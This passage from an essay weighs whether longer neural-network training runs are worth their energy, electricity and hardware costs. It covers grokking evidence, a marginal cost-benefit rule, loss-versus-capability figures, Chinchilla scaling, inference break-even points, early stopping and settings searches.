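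*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) provides the best-known evidence from a larger model. The researchers examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. They describe local grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levels off and accuracy on related test questions rises later. They found no moment at which the model as a whole began to generalise. But they studied mainly questions that the model answered correctly by the end of pretraining, and grouped them by when the correct answers began. That selection builds a late rise into each group's accuracy curve, so the study cannot show how often accuracy improves after the loss levels off.

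Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize Li and colleagues for fine-tuning each copy before testing it, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the delay. They tested models of 35 to 130 million parameters on grammar without fine-tuning them. The models learned to prefer correct sentences sooner when the key phrase had appeared in their training text. For five grammatical patterns, accuracy on unseen phrases caught up later. This all happened within the first 2,000 training steps, and the researchers had chosen patterns in which a delay was measurable, so the result gives no reason to extend a run that has been flat for weeks.

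Ordinary training records are not enough to tell whether a particular plateau will end. Xu notes that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to grok or might never generalise. Xu therefore measured how much the result of updating a network on batch A and then batch B differed from the result of updating it in the opposite order. This difference rose sharply before generalisation in all 15 bracket runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that did. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports another internal signal that gave about 12,000 steps of warning on average, but it explained only about half of the variation in the length of the wait.

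A signal that comes before every success can also appear in runs that never succeed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested for this by training 45 tiny language models on an artificial language, 30 that could learn to copy repeated sequences and 15 for which Howe had made this impossible. A component that links each word to the previous one formed a median of 975 steps (about 15% of the run) before copying appeared, and gave no false alarms. Training loss gave only 50 steps of warning, so it essentially detected the jump as it happened. In a second language, where the same component was useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn to copy. Howe fixed this by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's output.

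These forecasts work only when researchers know which ability they are waiting for and what forms before it. In separate tests on grokking, Howe found that thresholds tuned on one kind of task failed on another. Without a reliable signal, whether a flat run is worth extending depends on the chance of a jump in accuracy. If there were a 1% chance that another 240 kWh would bring a jump of 20 points, the average gain would be 0.2 points, or 1,200 kWh per point. At a 10% chance, it would be 120 kWh per point, which is less than the doubling on MNLI would take per point in the same example.

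## What a small gain is worth

Each further point of accuracy takes more energy as a training run gets longer. To decide when to stop, a developer also has to know what a point is worth, and McDonald and colleagues gave no figure for that. The standard rule in economics is to continue as long as the next stretch of training is worth more than it costs.

For a model that makes predictions, a gain in accuracy is worth roughly the number of errors it prevents times the value of preventing one. A developer should therefore extend a run if

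gain × uses × value of an avoided error > cost of energy + cost of hardware time + cost of delay

| Term | Meaning | How a developer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Rise in accuracy from the next stretch, as a fraction (0.7 points is 0.007) | Forecast from shorter runs, then check with repeated runs |
| Uses | Predictions the model will make before another model replaces it | Forecast, easily wrong by a factor of ten |
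| Value of an avoided error | What one more correct prediction is worth to users, in money | Judgement, sometimes helped by knowing what mistakes cost to fix |
| Cost of energy | Added kWh × price per kWh, plus any harm to people who don't pay the bill | Meters and invoices for the price, rough estimates for the harm |
| Cost of hardware time | Added GPU-hours × cost of one GPU-hour | Rental prices, or the purchase price spread over the chip's life |
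| Cost of delay | What users lose by getting the model later | Usually a guess |

The rule applies to each added stretch of training separately, because a run can be worthwhile overall even if its last stretch isn't.

D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, applied a rule of this kind to a very simple model, a straight line through zero whose only parameter is its slope. They started from Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy a computation must use if it discards its inputs. For fitting the line exactly to n data points, that minimum is

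minimum energy = k × T × ln 2 × (n × bits per data point − bits in the slope)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and the bits count the information in the stored numbers. With many data points the last term hardly matters, so even the theoretical minimum rises in proportion to the amount of data. The line's error behaves differently. Part of it comes from not knowing the slope exactly, and more data shrinks that part. The rest is noise in the data, which stays however many points there are. D'Ambrosia and colleagues let demand for the model's predictions depend on its error, then looked for the amount of data that maximizes profit. In some regimes, they found, the extra accuracy from more data is not worth the energy.

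Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, so we can't use this result to decide when to stop a real run. But in language-model pretraining, too, energy rises in proportion to the data and the loss levels off above zero.

### The same point at 50% and at 98%

A gain of 1 percentage point prevents ten errors in every thousand predictions, whatever the starting accuracy. Those ten can be a tiny or a very large share of the errors the model was making before the gain.

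| Change in accuracy | Errors per 1,000 predictions | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 500 → 490 | 2% |
| 80% to 81% | 200 → 190 | 5% |
| 90% to 91% | 100 → 90 | 10% |
| 98% to 99% | 20 → 10 | 50% |

If each prediction is used on its own and every error does the same harm, the value of a gain depends only on how many errors it removes, so the gains in all four rows are worth the same. Gadepally's online shop is close to this case. Ten more good product recommendations in a thousand are worth about as much to the shop at 70% accuracy as at 98%.

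A small accuracy gain matters more when a task needs many correct predictions in a row. The image classifier LeNet recognized 97.5% of handwritten digits after 4 epochs of training and 99.4% after 50. If a bank used it to read nine-digit account numbers, and errors on different digits were independent, it would read about 80% of the numbers completely right after the short run (0.975⁹) and about 95% after the long one (0.994⁹). A gain of 1.9 percentage points per digit becomes a gain of about 15 points per account number. Most of the long run's energy went to that gain, which seems wasteful for 1.9 points but much less so for 15.

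A threshold can have the same effect. If a hospital won't use a system that makes more than 15 errors per thousand cases, going from 98% to 99% accuracy gives the system all its value, while going from 50% to 51% adds none. A developer who knows of such a threshold should ask whether the training run can reach it, because a gain that falls short may have no value.

### Loss and ability

A 0.01 drop in a language model's loss is valuable only if it changes what the model can do, and drops of the same size can have different effects on its abilities.

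In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that show this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the loss of the company's base models, meaning the models as they stand after pretraining, from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured all of them on held-out text from its own code. The company calls the measure log-perplexity, which is another name for the average loss per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. Reversing the calculation gives the model's typical probability for the right token:

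typical probability = e^(−log-perplexity)

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a 2026 model about 0.76. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 37%, 40% and 47%. The 10 percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the 2026 model separate an early chatbot from a system that has begun producing major mathematics results, including solutions to open problems. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

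Du et al. (2024) suggests one reason why prediction is hard. The study tested language models on 12 datasets and found that pretraining loss predicted performance regardless of the size of the model or its training data. On some tasks, however, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even while they kept improving on other tasks. A small further fall in loss may therefore improve performance on those tasks a great deal near the threshold, but it makes no difference far above it.

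Lowering loss is also only one way to make a model more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI with a loss curve for Anthropic. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't measure anything the model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives the examples listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, with scores from an index of general capability.

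| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

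Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much improvement comes from outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. If it does, about half of recent progress would have happened without any fall in loss.

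OpenAI's losses also began falling faster in February 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The paper fits two straight lines to the losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year until then and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Scaling laws predict that the decline should slow if a developer simply keeps doubling the training data at a regular pace, because each doubling removes less loss than the one before.

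Outsiders can't be certain what caused the acceleration. Drawing on public information, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and put two years of accumulated research into one model in about March 2026. In this account, OpenAI followed that model with a series of larger training runs on computing power it already had. gw presents this as the explanation that others need to improve on, but does not claim it is certain.

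Anthropic's experience also suggests that much of the improvement came from better methods. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Of these causes, only the larger runs could include longer training, and developers who scale up usually enlarge the model too. Every point in OpenAI's record is a different model, with its own data, design and size. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside the company can work out how much computation, let alone energy, produced each 0.01 fall in loss. The record is a good reason not to dismiss a small fall in loss, but it is not evidence that extending a particular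 run would be worthwhile.

The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI's sample of held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did not correct for that, the losses before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

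### How often people use the model

The number of predictions a model makes can change the energy per avoided error by a factor of a million. In the running example, doubling a 240 kWh run uses another 240 kWh and raises accuracy by 0.7 points. That extra energy is fixed, so each avoided error takes less of it as the number of predictions grows.

| Predictions | Errors avoided | Training energy per avoided error |
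|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 34 kWh |
| 1 million | 7,000 | 34 Wh |
| 1 billion | 7 million | 0.034 Wh |

According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI, an average American household uses about 29 kWh of electricity a day, and a free chatbot uses around 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message. If the model makes 1,000 predictions, preventing one error takes more electricity than a household uses in a day, but if it makes a million, preventing one takes about as much as 57 of those chatbot replies.

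These are net figures. A model trained for longer usually corrects many errors but makes some new ones, and users may mind a new error in something that used to work more than they welcome a correction.

A small accuracy gain is worth least when the model is a leaderboard entry that nobody deploys. Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading AI conferences and found that most named better accuracy as their main contribution (90% at ACL, 80% at NeurIPS and 75% at CVPR). They also noted that leaderboards typically list accuracy but not the resources used. If a model's only use is a benchmark of 10,000 questions, a 0.7-point gain means 70 more right answers at about 3.4 kWh each, and the researchers already had those answers. The gain has no value of its own, though the training run can still be worthwhile for what other people learn from it.

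BERT was different because Google published the trained parameters, so everyone who fine-tuned the model could benefit from the second 500,000 steps. With a gain of almost 1 point, it would not have taken very many uses to bring the energy per avoided error down to a few watt-hours. The extra training may therefore have been worth its energy, even though it is the best-known example of a poor trade.

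In medicine, a small accuracy gain can be worth its energy even if the model is used relatively little, because each avoided error is worth so much. Suppose a model with the 0.7-point gain reads 100,000 scans and gets 700 more of them right. The longer training then uses about 0.34 kWh per additional correct reading. At 15 cents per kWh, the electricity for all the extra training costs $36, so preventing a single needless follow-up examination would more than repay it. It is harder to know whether patients would benefit. The model might make fewer false alarms but miss just as many tumours, and a benchmark gain of this size might disappear on images from another hospital.

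The most widely used chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that one more day of training in a hypothetical run on 20,000 GPUs would use about 540,000 kWh, as much as 18,600 American households use in a day. Ostrovsky puts ChatGPT's users at roughly 1 billion a week in June 2026. Divided among that many people, the extra day comes to about 0.54 Wh each, slightly less than one reply from a free chatbot uses.

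The energy per person is small, but so is the improvement from training longer. A 91st day after 90 days of pretraining adds 1.1% to the data. At the Chinchilla exponent of 0.28, this cuts the data-related part of the loss by about 0.3%, and it is unclear whether any user would notice.

The number of training runs matters too. Schwartz and colleagues estimate the cost of an AI result as proportional to

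cost per example × number of training examples × number of experiments

In the example, doubling only the final run adds 240 kWh. A developer who tries 20 settings and doubles the run for each adds 4,800 kWh for the same 0.7-point gain, or nearly 700 Wh per avoided error over a million predictions. Only one of the 20 models is used, but the calculation should include the energy for all of them. Some searches are much larger. Schwartz and colleagues describe a Google project that trained over 12,800 networks to look for better designs. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs make up less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use for research and development.

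### Electricity and hardware on one bill

The doubling in the example also takes 800 GPU-hours, which cost most developers far more than the electricity. Ostrovsky puts the inflation-adjusted US electricity price at roughly 15 to 20 cents per kWh between 2000 and 2024. At 15 cents, the electricity for a GPU-hour that uses 0.3 kWh costs 4.5 cents. Morrison and colleagues estimated that the whole data centre used 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour when training Olmo 3, which would cost about 20 cents.

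The price of a GPU-hour depends on the chip and the contract, so the table works out the share for three illustrative prices.

| Cost of a GPU-hour | Electricity's share at 0.3 kWh | Electricity's share at 1.35 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4.5% | 20% |
| $2 | 2.3% | 10% |
| $4 | 1.1% | 5% |

Large data centres may pay less than 15 cents for electricity, which would lower these shares. Ostrovsky likewise calls energy costs small relative to hardware costs, and infers that companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

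At $2 per GPU-hour, a price that would normally include electricity, the extension costs $1,600, of which about $36 is for electricity. Over a million predictions, that is 23 cents per avoided error, including half a cent for electricity. If preventing an error is worth 10 cents, the extension is not worth its cost, because of the price of the chips. Even if electricity became ten times as expensive, the bill would rise by only about 20%.

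McDonald and colleagues expect a long run for a marginal gain to become counterproductive once the evaluation includes energy. Such a run is usually already counterproductive for a commercial developer who counts only money, because the extra hours add to hardware costs. Stopping to save hardware time also saves energy.

Electricity counts for more when the hardware is free to the person using it. A university researcher on a shared cluster may pay nothing for an extra night on GPUs that would otherwise sit idle. Energy is then the main real cost, since the run takes little hardware time from anyone else, but the researcher doesn't pay for that either. McDonald and colleagues were in a similar position and ran many of their experiments when their computing system was less busy. Asking researchers in this position to count energy could change what they do.

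Delay can outweigh both. Suppose the model in the example makes its million predictions over a year, about 2,740 a day, and replaces an older model that is 5 points less accurate. The extension takes another 100 hours, during which the old model makes about 11,400 predictions and about 570 errors that the new one would have avoided. Over the year, the extra training prevents 7,000 errors, so the delay cancels about 8% of the benefit. But if another model takes over after a month, the extra training prevents only about 575 errors, and the delay cancels nearly all of the benefit. A long final stretch of training is therefore harder to justify when developers replace their models often.

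### Costs that fall on other people

The electricity bill doesn't include harm to people who have no part in the decision, such as climate damage, which is the most widespread. Suppose each kWh causes 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide emissions and each tonne causes $200 of damage. The extra 240 kWh then cause 96 kg of emissions and about $19 of damage. That adds about 50% to the electricity cost, but only about 1% to the $1,600 total. A developer who paid for this damage in full would rarely train for a noticeably shorter time.

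The damage per kWh depends heavily on the power source. McDonald and colleagues used 782 kWh for all their experiments, about 760 of them on a cluster that ran largely on carbon-free hydroelectricity. Ostrovsky estimates that non-renewable sources supply about 57% of the US grid's energy, but that their share of data centres' energy rose from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026 because AI developers who can't get a grid connection quickly enough burn natural gas on site.

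On-site generation can matter much more to people who live nearby than a carbon price suggests. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power the Colossus 1 data centre, where it trained Grok 4, a model with users around the world. Ostrovsky compares the energy of Grok 4's final training run to a year's supply for a town of 4,000 Americans. According to a 2025 analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME*, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived.

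Evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing demand went along with lower average retail prices across US states, which can happen when more customers share the cost of existing power lines. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an especially large share of the power, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some industry observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts, noting that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

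All these costs depend on total electricity use, and extending a single training run barely changes that total. Ostrovsky estimates that AI accounts for a few per cent of US power consumption, compared with 12% for air conditioning, and that all data centres produce less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. But the power that data centres need has roughly doubled every year. If every developer extends runs because each extension is cheap, local residents and other electricity customers bear costs that the developers don't count.

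### How much weight energy should get

Schwartz and colleagues made the best-known argument for judging research on efficiency as well as accuracy. They used the term Red AI for research that improves accuracy through massive computation, and Green AI for research that gets new results without using more computation. They also wanted researchers to publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running each model. They considered Red AI valuable but overly dominant, and accepted that more computation still improved results, though with diminishing returns.

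They were partly concerned about access. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, took about 25,000 GPU-hours to train, which few university groups could afford. A field that rewards only the highest score shuts out a student with a laptop, whatever the carbon emissions. This argument doesn't depend on electricity being a large share of the cost.

Schwartz and colleagues also chose to compare papers by their number of arithmetic operations, because electricity use depends on the hardware and carbon emissions depend on the local grid. Counting operations suits a comparison between two methods, but a developer deciding whether to extend a run needs the electricity and carbon figures, and also needs to know how much weight to give efficiency relative to accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues asked for more weight on efficiency but didn't say how much.

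McDonald and colleagues went further and discouraged overtraining and extensive searches through settings. They asked authors to describe how they saved energy, and reviewers to consider whether a new method really works better or was just tuned with more computation. They wrote mainly for researchers in language processing. Premise 3 is strongest for that audience, because many research models have few uses and reviewers can see only what authors report.

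There is also a serious case that small gains are valuable. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, which reinforcement learning then helps it use. A small improvement in the base model can therefore carry over to every product built on it, and accuracy on one benchmark would reflect little of its value. Customers also seem willing to pay for better models. Ostrovsky reports that revenue at the fastest-growing AI company has risen about tenfold a year, and that larger, more capable models attract enough extra demand to outweigh savings from better hardware and software.

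Revenue is a fair sign that capability as a whole is worth its energy to the people who pay for it. It doesn't show what the last tenth of a training run contributed, and it leaves out people who breathe the pollution from generating that energy but don't use the model. The hope that AI will offset its energy use by cutting emissions elsewhere, for example by running heating systems and power grids more efficiently, is a weak argument for training a language model longer. Ostrovsky notes that many of these savings would come from older kinds of machine learning rather than from large language models.

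Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a gain is worth. Two people can agree on every energy measurement and still reach opposite conclusions about the same 0.7-point gain if one is thinking of a benchmark entry and the other of a chatbot with a billion users.

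## Other ways to spend the same energy

A longer run can be a poor choice even when its gain in accuracy is worth more than the energy it uses, because another use of that energy might bring more. The *opportunity cost* of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. In the running example, doubling a 240 kWh run adds 240 kWh and raises accuracy by 0.7 points. If better settings would bring the same gain for 60 kWh, the longer run wastes 180 kWh, however much the gain is worth. The decision rule in the previous section compares a longer run only with stopping, so a developer also has to compare it with other uses of the energy.

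### A larger model

A language model can improve by processing more text or by having more parameters. Both take more computation, meaning more arithmetic operations, and a common approximation is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Doubling either the size or the text doubles the computation and, on the same chips, roughly doubles the energy.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study that produced the Chinchilla formula, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. In one experiment they set nine levels of computation and tried several model sizes at each. Loss was high for small models, which lacked capacity, and for very large ones, which used up the computation before processing enough text. As computation grew, the best model size and the best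 amount of text grew in about equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter.

In the Chinchilla formula, loss is lowest for a given amount of computation when

α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β

At that point, increasing the number of parameters (N) by 1% lowers the loss as much as increasing the number of tokens (D) by 1%. Beyond it, extra training computation lowers the loss more when used for a larger model than for a longer run. The table applies the original constants to a model with 1 billion parameters.

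| Tokens per parameter so far | Loss removed by doubling the tokens | Loss removed by doubling the model's size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.080 |

Doubling the model's size reduces loss about as much as doubling the number of training tokens when the model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and almost three times as much at 1,000 tokens per parameter.

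The rule overturned advice from 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this advice partly to learning-rate schedules. The 2020 study used the same schedule for every model and took the losses of shorter runs from partway through longer ones. The models were unfinished at that point, as BERT's halfway copy may have been, so training on less text looked worse than it was.

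Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also needs about a quarter as much computation at each use. The comparison is a single pair of runs, and the researchers also changed the optimizer and the mix of text, so using fewer parameters and more tokens may not explain all of the 7.6-point gain.

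Later estimates mostly keep the rule but lower the ratio. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text. With a lower ratio, a larger model becomes the better use of energy earlier in training.

### The energy of every later use

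The Chinchilla rule ignores the extra energy that a larger model uses every time someone runs it. If a longer run and a larger model would reach the same accuracy, the longer run wins after

break-even uses = (extra training energy for the longer run − extra training energy for the larger model) ÷ extra energy per use of the larger model

Suppose a larger model would gain the same 0.7 points with 100 kWh of extra training, but would use 0.1 Wh more per prediction. Training the smaller model for longer takes 140 kWh more than training the larger one, but its lower energy use per prediction makes up the difference after 1.4 million predictions.

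Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, applied this idea to language models. They counted 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token processed in use, then looked for the model that reached a given loss with the least total computation. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 13 billion parameters and 577 billion training tokens has the same loss as one with 8.3 billion parameters and 967 billion training tokens. The smaller model takes about 7% more computation to train but saves 9.4 billion operations on every token it processes afterwards, so its total computation is lower after about 350 billion tokens.

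That is about 1.2 billion requests at the 285 tokens per request that Sardana and colleagues assumed. A service with 10 million users who each send ten requests a day would receive that many in 12 days, but most research models never will.

The break-even probably comes sooner than you would expect from counting operations. Sardana and colleagues assumed that GPUs run at 50% of their peak speed in training but at 1% when generating text, because a model produces its output one token at a time. They found that a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters that processes 2 trillion tokens in use needs only 1.3% more operations than the best model of equal quality, but costs 36% more.

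But the formula overstates what very long training achieves. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss never levelled off, even in the longest run of the smallest model, but it fell more slowly than expected from curves fitted to shorter runs. The model with 8.3 billion parameters might therefore need more than 967 billion tokens to match the larger model, which would delay the break-even point.

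The energy an image classifier uses per picture can rise steeply with its accuracy. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, measured the energy that 1,200 ImageNet models used to classify a picture and found that it varied by a factor of about 10,000. The first tenfold increase in energy went with a rise in accuracy from 40% to 80%, the second with a rise to 87%, the third with a rise to 90%, and the fourth with almost no further gain.

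Like Thompson and colleagues' ImageNet figures, these compare different networks, so they don't show what longer training would have added to any of them. They do show that switching networks to go from 87% to 90% accuracy multiplies the energy used per picture by about ten.

Yang and colleagues also tested a common method of estimating energy from a model's operation count and the GPU's rated speed and power. It underestimated the measured energy by a factor of about three on average and nearly 40 in the worst cases. A break-even point calculated in operations is therefore a rough guide to the break-even point in energy.

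Developers of small language models now train far past the Chinchilla ratio. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collects the published sizes and token counts of 257 base models. Among the dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter, 52 times the Chinchilla ratio. This can make sense because many people use these models, and a small one also fits on hardware with little memory, though by the table above it would be a mistake if only training used energy. According to Yang and colleagues, Meta once reported that 10% of the power capacity in its AI systems went to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to inference. With a split like that, extra training that allows a smaller model can easily save more energy in use than it takes.

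The case for long training of small models is stronger still when a system attempts each problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the same computation, a model a quarter of the size can make four attempts at a problem instead of one. If the large model solves a problem 50% of the time and the small one 30%, at least one of the small model's four attempts succeeds 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Roberts, Cho and colleagues (*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, 2026) fitted this kind of trade-off to 106 models. The best choice was to train a much smaller model for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They then built some heavily overtrained models, which did better than Chinchilla-style ones, even after fine-tuning.

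That calculation assumes we can pick out the right answer from the k attempts, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for an essay. Repeated attempts also help less than in the example when some problems are far too hard for the small model. All the models Roberts and colleagues fitted had under 1 billion parameters, so their recommendations for large models are extrapolations.

Developers run short of good text in very long training runs, so they repeat it, and each repeat helps less than the last. Huang and colleagues tested another use for that computation, a change to the network called latent feedback. It passes the network's final internal state for one token into its input for the next. With 400 different tokens per parameter and enough computation for two epochs, the modified models reached the same loss as ordinary ones with 44% to 48% less computation. With only 12.5 tokens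 per parameter, they needed 8% more. According to the researchers' fitted formula, a slightly larger ordinary model would have reached an even lower loss with the same training computation, but it would need more computation each time it was used. Their largest model had 778 million parameters.

### Better settings

A run that seems to need more time may just have poor settings. In *The Power of Training*, Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify photographs of faces and recognise physical activities from body sensors. They tried 16 combinations of batch size and learning rate on three types of GPU. The best combination usually used less than a fifth of the energy of the worst.

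The learning rate hardly affected the energy used per epoch, but it changed how many epochs a network needed. The networks failed to converge at the highest rate and learned slowly at the lowest. Batch size mattered more because it changed how efficiently the GPU worked. Small batches suited the photographs but left the GPU partly idle on the sensor data, where each example is tiny. No single setting was best for both tasks.

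"Up to 5 times" compares the best and worst settings in a grid that included some bad choices, so a developer who already uses sensible settings has less to gain. The runs also did not all end at exactly the same accuracy, because the researchers only required each one to pass 80% before it stopped. They measured only the energy the GPUs used.

Finding good settings takes energy too. Trying all 16 combinations uses at least 16 times as much energy as the best run and over three times as much as the worst. Even a developer who would otherwise have used the worst settings would have to train the model at least three more times to recover the extra energy. A full search therefore makes more sense for a model retrained every month than for one trained once.

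### Stopping early

*Early stopping* ends a run when further training no longer seems to help. After each epoch, the developer measures the model on held-out examples and saves a copy if the result is the best so far. If the best result hasn't improved for a set number of epochs, known as the *patience*, the run stops and the developer keeps the best copy.

How much energy early stopping saves depends on its patience, the number of epochs it waits for an improvement before ending the run. Geißler and colleagues used a patience of 40 epochs. With that setting, a network that peaks at epoch 15 trains until epoch 55 and uses 73% of its training energy after the peak. With a patience of 5 epochs, it stops at epoch 20 and uses 25% after the peak.

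The main risk of a short patience is stopping before a real improvement. A few unlucky measurements can look like a plateau, and a network may improve again when the learning rate falls near the end of its schedule. Late generalisation, as in grokking, is rarer, but a short patience would miss that too.

In *Energy-efficient neural network training through runtime layer freezing*, Domingo Reguero, Martínez-Fernández and Verdecchia (2025) took an image classifier already trained on ImageNet and trained its upper layers for 50 epochs on each of 12 sets of images. Stopping at epoch 17 or earlier significantly lowered accuracy, but from epoch 18 on they found no significant difference from the full 50 epochs. Energy per epoch showed a trend over time in only two of the series they tested, which is consistent with premise 1. Stopping at epoch 18 would therefore save about 64% of the energy.

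The researchers also built a program that forecasts accuracy and energy during a run to decide when to stop and whether to freeze layers (stop updating them). On average, training with it used 56.5% less energy than the full 50 epochs and ended with validation accuracy 2.38% higher in relative terms. Freezing cut the energy of an epoch by only about 16%, so most of the saving came from stopping early.

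That saving depends heavily on the comparison with 50 epochs of training, which the researchers chose because it was far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, usually epoch 10 to 15. Someone who would otherwise have trained for 20 epochs would save much less.

Their stopping rule also has the weakness that it depends on the unit of energy. The program divides accuracy by the energy used so far and stops when this score is falling by 1 per epoch. If energy were measured in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, the score would be 1,000 times smaller and the program would stop much earlier. The choice of unit therefore determines, by accident, how much energy a point of accuracy is worth.

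Early stopping helps most with small datasets, where a network starts to memorise its examples. In language-model pretraining, held-out loss usually keeps falling slowly, so a rule that stops training when the loss plateaus may never take effect.

A developer who is comparing settings can save more by stopping the weak runs. *Successive halving* starts many short runs, drops the worse half, trains the rest for twice as long and repeats until one is left. Suppose a developer wants to compare 16 settings and a full run uses 240 kWh. Training all 16 to the end would use 3,840 kWh. With successive halving, the rounds look like this:

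| Runs still going | Length reached, as a share of a full run | Energy added in this round (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/16 | 240 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 120 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 120 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 120 |
| 1 | Full | 120 |

The total is 720 kWh, or 81% less. If each round has to start from scratch, for example because the learning-rate schedule depends on the length of the run, the total rises to 1,200 kWh. The method's weakness is that it favours settings that improve quickly at first. A low learning rate that would have given the best final model may look poor after a sixteenth of the run and be among the first eliminated.

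### Shortcuts that fade in longer runs

Researchers have proposed many changes to training that are meant to reach the same accuracy with less computation. Some skip layers, some train only on the most useful examples, and others update the parameters differently. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these on the language models BERT and T5. The gains vanished when each method was compared with an ordinary run that used the same amount of computation and whose learning rate had fully decayed by the end.

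Such gains can arise when a method is compared with an unfinished run. A method that makes fast early progress easily beats an ordinary run that is partway through its schedule, but not one that has completed a schedule of the same length. A developer who wants to replace the last part of a long run with a shortcut should therefore ask for a comparison between finished runs of that length.

### Starting later

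A developer can also put off training until better chips and methods are available. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, modelled this choice for a developer who has a fixed sum to spend on chips and a fixed deadline. Suppose the computation that a dollar buys grows at a rate g. A run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T gets

computation per dollar = H₀ × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

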